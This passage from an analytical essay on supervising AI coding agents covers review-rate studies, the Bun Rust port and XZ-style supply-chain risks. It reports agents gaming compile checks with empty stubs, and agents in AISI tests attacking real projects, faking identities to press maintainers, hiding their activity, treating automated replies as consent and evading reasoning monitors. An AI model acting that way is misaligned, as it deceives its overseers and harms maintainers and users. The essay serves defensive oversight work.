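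The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of those approvals were probably quick, though an approval without a comment may still follow a careful reading.

Reviewers didn't seem to review AI-written code less strictly than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The decline in comments affected the company's code as a whole.

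### Why flat revert rates don't show careful review

The company still merged most of its pull requests, though the rate fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Neither rate measures how carefully people reviewed the code.

The merge rate records how often changes get through. A team that stopped reading changes altogether would have a very high one.

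A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of repairing it. This often happens quickly after a crash. But a security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it, and the flaw behind CVE-2019-12819 stayed in the kernel for five years. The data from He and colleagues end ten months after the company set its target.

More pull requests also lower the revert rate if the number of reverts stays the same. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the revert rate fell even though the number of reverts rose.

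Teams often repair faulty code instead of reverting it, so He and colleagues also checked for bug fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were just busier. This check would probably have revealed many obvious bugs if they existed, but it would have missed a fix made by a colleague or one made a month later.

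AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to catch, so reverts could have stayed flat even as human review became shallower. The data can't separate these explanations. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly, which seems right.

### A million new lines in eleven days

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in the language Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, including use-after-frees. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised Claude agents, up to about 64 at a time, as they translated all 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 11 days in May 2026. He thinks three engineers would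 have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is an insider's account, though an unusually detailed one.

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about one line per second, day and night. He read "a lot of the code", comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but gives no figure. He also read the agents' output and the guides they followed, and checked whether the AI reviewers were finding real differences between the two versions.

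At least two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of work, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. In one example Sumner gives, the reviewer had only the diff and an instruction to assume that the code was wrong. The code passed a piece of memory to a library, then freed it immediately, before the library had finished with it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer spotted the use-after-free.

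Tests provided most of the remaining assurance. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Debian, the suite had more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

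Someone still had to read the agents' output, because an agent could pass an automatic check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, the agents started replacing functions with errors with empty stand-ins. He changed their instructions and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped after a few hours.

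The port introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the old version didn't have, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the program worked during debugging and failed for users. A reviewer comparing the two versions side by side might not have noticed, because the lines nearly matched. Another regression was easier to see because an agent had left in a temporary value with a comment calling it a stand-in. That value reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

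Nineteen known regressions is a good result for a program of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program defines the right behaviour and already has a huge set of tests. A new feature has no earlier version to match and no existing tests. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test, and the backdoored XZ library would have passed any test of whether it decompressed files correctly.

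Much of the security work came after the merge. The team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing of the code that reads input files. The fuzzing has led to about 15 pull requests, which people review. Sumner points out that merging the port wasn't the same as releasing it, but Claude Code had started using it by 17 June, about five weeks after the merge.

### Agent-written pull requests in open source

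Open-source projects often have no spare reviewers for extra pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub repositories and found that 61% had no review. AI alone reviewed most of the others, and people took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

Much of this seems to depend on the repository. Where the researchers could compare pull requests within the same repositories, 71% of the agent-written ones received a review, against 65% of the human-written ones. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

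About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Excluding these instructions and other automated commands, people wrote about 0.6 comments per reviewed agent-written pull request and 1.1 per reviewed human-written one. Both figures overstate how much reviewing people did, because they include remarks like "thanks".

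*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at pull requests that people had made with the help of AI. Of those that were merged, 79% had received no review or comment from anyone except their author. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got these pull requests merged in less than a day on average, with less scrutiny than core members received. Contributors with no ownership waited longer when they worked without AI. A cautious project would give newcomers extra scrutiny whether or not they used AI.

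He and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, agent-written pull requests merged faster than human-written ones, but projects accepted them less often. At the company they studied, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others and took longer to merge. The difference may arise because a company's reviewers know the author and will probably have to work with the code later, while a volunteer maintainer can close a stranger's pull request.

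When people do review AI-written code, they may discuss it more. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. This agrees with the extra comments at He and colleagues' company. It also fits *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. But the survey relied on respondents' own accounts, and they reported largely the same checks for AI-written and human-written pull requests.

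Reviewers can discuss some pull requests more without covering more of the code. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents.

None of these figures measures how many security faults were found after a merge. He and colleagues counted later bug fixes, which cover faults of every kind and exclude vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed. It is therefore unclear whether agent-written code contains more vulnerabilities than human-written code after an equally brief review.

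### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers can keep up with coding agents, and they can have access to more than the diff. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had a known bug, but nobody told the reviewers this. They had the title, description and diff, and could also search the project's files as they stood before the change, read the project's earlier history and run code.

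In half of the cases, human reviewers caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, people found it later, and the researchers traced it to the pull request that introduced it. Three AI models then judged by majority vote whether any of the agent's findings matched the known bug. The researchers checked 40 of these judgements by hand and found very close agreement.

The best agent used Claude Opus 5. Its first five findings included the known bug 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes.

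Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their sample. The sample was built so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. Adding the two assumes that people will review just as carefully alongside an AI reviewer. But at He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half as AI review spread.

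The agents' odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. They did worse on larger changes. They also did worse on pull requests that fixed bugs, possibly because they concentrated on whether the fix worked and missed its other effects. Wu and Lu planted their flaws in bug fixes. Some agents also accepted misleading descriptions or code comments, and even the best agent ran code in only about 10% of its steps.

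Performance also fell, by up to 25.5%, on 800 pull requests from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs in these pull requests were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source set, and this difference explained about a fifth of the performance gap. The private code was not in the models' training data, but some of the public code may have been, so the open-source results may slightly overstate the models' performance.

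These tests cover bugs of all kinds that people eventually noticed. They don't measure the catch rate for vulnerabilities, let alone ones that somebody tried to hide. Anthropic estimates from a retrospective test that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company was testing its own product, and many of those bugs may have had nothing to do with security.

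### False alarms and extra reviewers

Yang and colleagues' benchmark measures how many known bugs an agent finds, but a project also needs to know how many of the agent's findings are false alarms. On pull requests with bugs that people had found after the merge, the best agent made almost seven findings per review. Each pull request had only one known bug, so most findings concerned something else. Some may have been real bugs that nobody had reported, and others false alarms.

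Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a serious vulnerability, and an AI reviewer catches 72% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes. In 10,000 changes, it would flag about 7 vulnerabilities and 500 harmless changes. Someone would have to read all the flagged changes, though only about one in 70 would contain a serious vulnerability.

Developers seem to ignore most of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. Some rejected suggestions may be correct but trivial. The paper also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant. Pull requests in that study also took longer to close on average.

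Adding AI reviewers helps only modestly. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Extra copies of the same model probably miss many of the same problems. All of Bun's regressions got past the tests and at least two AI reviewers.

### What AI review does to human reviewers

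An AI review can also change what people look at. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews, and the AI's comments drew their attention to particular places. The experts found more minor problems but didn't find more of the serious ones. They also didn't finish faster or feel more confident.

This is disappointing, because Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were better at spotting severe bugs and people at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, so one would expect the two to complement each other. Stronger models might give human reviewers more help than the experts had in that study, but a person who starts from the AI's list may still look less carefully at anything the list leaves out.

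Some developers no longer read much of the code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code than those who learned it without AI. Reviewers need these skills, so heavy use of agents could reduce both the number of people able to review code well and the time they have for it.

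Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. Explaining a program's design is easier than knowing every line, so a team could pass the audit and still miss a small planted flaw. The audits would be better at finding teams that routinely approve work they don't understand.

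## Which lessons carry over to AI coding agents

The authors in the XZ and Linux cases were people, and neither case tells us directly how to supervise software. Applying them to coding agents takes an argument, which runs like this:

1. Harm can lie in a combination of changes that each look harmless.
2. Someone who approves changes one at a time does not see the combination.
3. Coding agents make many linked changes while working on a task.
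4. So approving an agent's changes one at a time cannot, by itself, rule out such harm.

The conclusion also applies to human contributors, and it matters more if agents make more linked changes than people do. It does not imply that the harm is likely or that reading single changes is a waste of time.

### How well the premises hold

Both cases support the idea that harm can come from a combination of changes, though XZ is a less clear example than it seems. The ifunc patches contained nothing malicious, and the test files did nothing without the altered build script. But the test files held a backdoor, and the script contained the instructions to start it. Both were disguised rather than harmless, and a reader who decoded either one would have found something wrong without seeing the rest.

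The line behind CVE-2019-12819 is a clearer example, because it did damage only when combined with a cleanup function already in the kernel. Someone supervising an agent won't find a flaw like this by reading everything the agent has written.

Reviewers of single changes can see some combinations, because they know code outside the diff and remember earlier patches. Kernel maintainers rejected all three faulty Minnesota patches, and Wu and Lu's count suggests that maintainers notice about a third of errors even when the line that frees the memory gives no hint that it does so. But reviewers can't see a combination whose other parts don't exist yet. The ifunc patches are an example, since Jia Tan packaged the code that used them about eight months later. It is therefore too strong to claim that a reviewer of single changes does not see the combination, but the conclusion requires only that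 some combinations can't be seen at review time.

Neither case shows whether agents make many linked changes. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied doubled their pull requests, but a count of pull requests doesn't show which ones depend on each other. In Bun's move to Rust, all the changes were in one diff, which was too long for one person to read in the time available. An agent can therefore produce more code than a reviewer can read, either in a single huge change or in a long series of small ones.

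### What neither case shows

| | XZ Utils | Linux kernel experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changes needed for the harm | Several, over about eight months | One for each flaw |
| What completed the harm | A build script added during packaging | The patch itself, joined to older code |
| Who could have refused | For the parts that held the backdoor, nobody but Jia Tan | The maintainers who received the patches |
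| What happened | The backdoor reached pre-release distributions | Reviewers rejected all three faulty patches |
| What exposed the problem | A slow login and some memory errors | Reviewers reading the patches |

Neither case shows independent reviewers approving every part of a harmful change that someone had divided up, and this is the evidence the argument most lacks. Jia Tan approved much of the XZ Utils attack alone, and the altered build script never came up for review. Each patch that Wu and Lu sent to Linux had to complete an existing flaw by itself.

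Honest mistakes offer a closer example of harm split across several changes. The pipe bug Kellermann found came from two changes, made in 2016 and 2020, that both entered the kernel through its normal process and did harm only together. This shows that such a flaw can arise by accident, but not how often someone could create one on purpose. The earlier estimate of a 10% chance that a reviewer would query a change split into five parts rests on invented numbers. Researchers could measure how often reviewers catch such flaws by showing one group a flaw in a single change and another group the same flaw split across several.

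### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has recorded agents trying to get malicious code past reviewers. It first saw this by accident, during an evaluation described in its *Incident Report*. The agents had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. Staff did 122 runs across seven models. They left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity.

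Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are unreliable because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then used false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that quotes AISI's technical report, reproduces a timeline of about 34 hours. During that time, an outsider publicly warned that the change contained malware, and a second account run by the agent then claimed to have reviewed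 the code and found nothing.

The malicious code was in one proposed change, so the incident tested ordinary review, which worked. But it is only one case, and AISI warns that in several of the incidents the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no filters. The instructions probably contributed. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and some systems that they couldn't, but, as OpenAI notes, it didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error also led agents to believe that the puzzle had no solution within the rules. These conditions explain how agents could reach strangers, but they explain the false identities less fully. AISI notes that agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed to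 solve the task properly.

In September AISI tested for this behaviour deliberately, with the classifiers again switched off, in a simulation that touched no live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, one made through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

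One part of this test resembles XZ more closely than the July incident does. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra sent harmless contributions first and posted support under other names, and that the reviewer in the simulation then approved the malicious code. The harmless contributions built trust, as Jia Tan's early patches did, but they don't appear to have been parts of the attack itself, so this isn't the missing example of a divided change either. Approval in a simulation is also weak evidence of what a real maintainer would do.

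AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a test might attack more often because it treats the targets as fictional, or less often because it treats the task as an exam.

OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both this result and AISI's ranking can be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because AISI built its test around a known failure, and a model can improve on average across many situations while getting worse in one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

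### Running the same agent again

Investigators can't return Jia Tan to February 2024 to find out what would have changed the outcome, but they can put an AI agent back in almost exactly the situation in which it acted and test this. In October, AISI and Anthropic published analyses that did so.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted models from one point in the July record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Every replay began at a point where an attack had followed, so 83% isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 would attack across all tasks. But the gap between models suggests that the situation alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

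AISI also edited the summary of earlier work that the model received, to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings*. When researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often said yes and then went ahead. In its written reasoning, it frequently treated the real target as simulated. For anyone supervising an agent, a correct answer about a rule is therefore poor evidence that the agent will follow it.

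### A human attacker and an agent compared

**Reputation.** Jia Tan did about 14 months of useful work before Collin granted commit access, and gained control of releases within months of that. An agent at a company usually doesn't need to build a reputation, because it works under the account of a developer whom reviewers already trust. A stranger's agent does, and the accounts in the July incident were new and unconvincing. But an agent can create false identities with little effort, so losing one matters little. When the outsider challenged the code in July, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Jia Tan had spent more than two years on one identity by the time of the backdoored release, so losing it would have been a much greater setback.

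Jia Tan took about 28 months to get from a first patch to the first backdoored release, while the July effort took less than two days. A slow attack gives other people time to discover it by chance, as Freund did five weeks after the release, but a fast one may be over before anyone has reason to look. Haste also makes an attack cruder. The July agent asked for approval of a suspicious change, and it was easy to refuse because, like the people who wrote to OpenJS, it had no record of useful work.

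**Number of copies.** Whoever ran the accounts around XZ had to write each message and keep each character consistent. A company can start dozens of copies of an agent in minutes, and Sumner ran up to about 64 at once. Copies can check each other's work, but they probably share blind spots, so their reviews are less independent than a second opinion usually is. In July, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same puzzle and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Agents in later runs found and used them, although AISI hadn't set the agents up to work together.

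**Power to publish.** Jia Tan could build and sign releases because Collin had given Jia Tan that role. An agent has the powers its operator grants and any others it manages to obtain, which can be extensive. In an earlier evaluation that Anthropic analysed in September, Mythos 5 obtained credentials and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python packages, without proposing a change that anyone could review. Security scanners installed the package, and the model used credentials it found that way to reach a real security company's database.

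**Records.** The overseer of an AI agent has the clearest advantage in record-keeping. Nobody knows what Jia Tan did between commits, and investigators were left to argue about time zones. An agent's operator can keep a record of every command the agent ran, every file it opened and usually the reasoning it wrote along the way. When Anthropic looked for other cases like its own, it scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. That search, which would not be possible for human contributors, found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

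A record of an agent's actions helps stop an attack only if someone reads it in time. AISI's transcripts covered the July attack from the beginning, but the alarm came on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, when general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

An agent's written reasoning is also less trustworthy than a list of its actions. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the July behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made it look justified, although the company says the safeguards on its released models would have flagged it. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. A network log shows that an agent contacted an outside server, whatever reason the agent gave.

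**Limits set in advance.** Collin could hardly have restricted a fellow maintainer to certain files and websites, and trying would have offended an honest one. An operator can restrict an agent this way before it starts without offending anyone. The limits have to be technical, because an agent may not follow written rules. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI had narrowed its instructions, and Kumari makes the same point about an agent that has working credentials and a route to a forbidden service. AISI now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Restricting the network makes an agent less convenient to use, because it can't download a missing tool without internet access.

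### What follows for supervising agents

The most direct response to the risk of harmless-looking commits adding up to a backdoor is to review the whole task as well as its parts. Git can compare the project before and after an agent's task in a single diff. Developers can keep the small commits, which they need for tracing faults, and have someone read the combined diff before release. It is often shorter than the separate commits put together, because it leaves out lines that the agent added and later removed.

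Whole-task review takes more attention when reviewers have the least to spare. Ten pull requests of 61 lines, the median at He and colleagues' company, come to about 610 lines. That is nearly four times the length of the changes Braz and colleagues gave their volunteers, many of whom missed the planted flaws. Whole-task review therefore seems best suited to work that touches something important, such as logins, payments or the code that installs updates. It needs to cover every agent and person who worked on the task, since the ifunc patches came from "Hans Jansen" and would not have appeared in a list of Jia Tan's changes. It will still miss a flaw like CVE-2019-12819, where half of the problem is in old code. Finding that flaw requires searching the rest of the project, which an AI reviewer with access to all the files may do more thoroughly than a person.

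Someone other than the author should approve each change. For agents, a second account is not enough, as the July incident shows, and a second copy of the same model is only partly independent. The approver should be a named person the project already knows, or at least a different model whose instructions the author can't edit. This rule will be hardest for small projects, which may have only one maintainer. In a large company, it adds to a review load that has already doubled for each reviewer.

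Approval also has to come from a person who is present. In AISI's September test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as consent, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so in one respect Astra behaved better. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight should have it treat the lack of a human reply as a refusal, although the agent will then sometimes wait until morning with the work half done.

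Withholding release rights from agents is probably the easiest of these measures. An agent can prepare a release without holding the signing key or the password for a package site, and a person can then start an automated build from the reviewed repository. Releases are much less frequent than changes, so this takes little human time in most projects. It burdens teams that release many times a day, and it delays urgent security fixes when nobody authorized to release is available. Those teams could release routine updates automatically and require a person only when a release changes sensitive files.

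Tests and build files belong on that list of sensitive files. Developers usually treat them as support material, and XZ's attacker hid almost everything in them. An agent that can edit the tests can also change the standard people use to judge its work. Bun's agents took a similar shortcut with their empty stand-ins. But requiring a person to review every edited test would stop most work, since good practice is to add tests with each feature. A narrower rule would cover changes that delete or loosen existing tests, new binary samples without a program that generates them, and anything that alters how the software is built or released.

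### The case for tests and small reversible changes

Many developers would reply that this is far too much supervision for ordinary code, where most faults are accidental and do little harm. If a button stops working, somebody notices, reverts the change and loses an hour. Small changes and good tests make this process fast without anyone having to read every line, and people have always shipped code that nobody completely understood.

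There is decent evidence on this side. Sumner's team replaced half a million lines and found 19 regressions, all since fixed. He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality when their company's output doubled. AISI's incidents happened in tests designed to bring out hacking ability, with the safeguards off. On 21 July, days before the incident, AISI had reported cheating in all of its evaluations of that ability, so these tasks may draw out behaviour that routine programming doesn't. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Reviewers who suspect every small fix of being part of a conspiracy will have less attention left for changes that need closer review.

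This view is right for most work. Its weak point is the word "reversible", because a revert changes only the repository. It doesn't remove a package from the machines of people who installed it, make leaked passwords secret again or clean a compromised server. Collin and Debian withdrew the backdoored XZ versions within days, but Binarly was still finding them in public container images in August 2025.

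It makes sense to set the level of review by how bad and how permanent the damage from a change could be, whoever or whatever wrote the code. A team might let agents merge changes to an internal dashboard once the tests pass, with no other check, but require two people to approve even a one-line change to a login service. Under this rule, liblzma would have received light review, because it was a compression library and hardly anyone knew that it ran inside sshd. So a team has to find out which programs load a piece of code before deciding that it needs less review.
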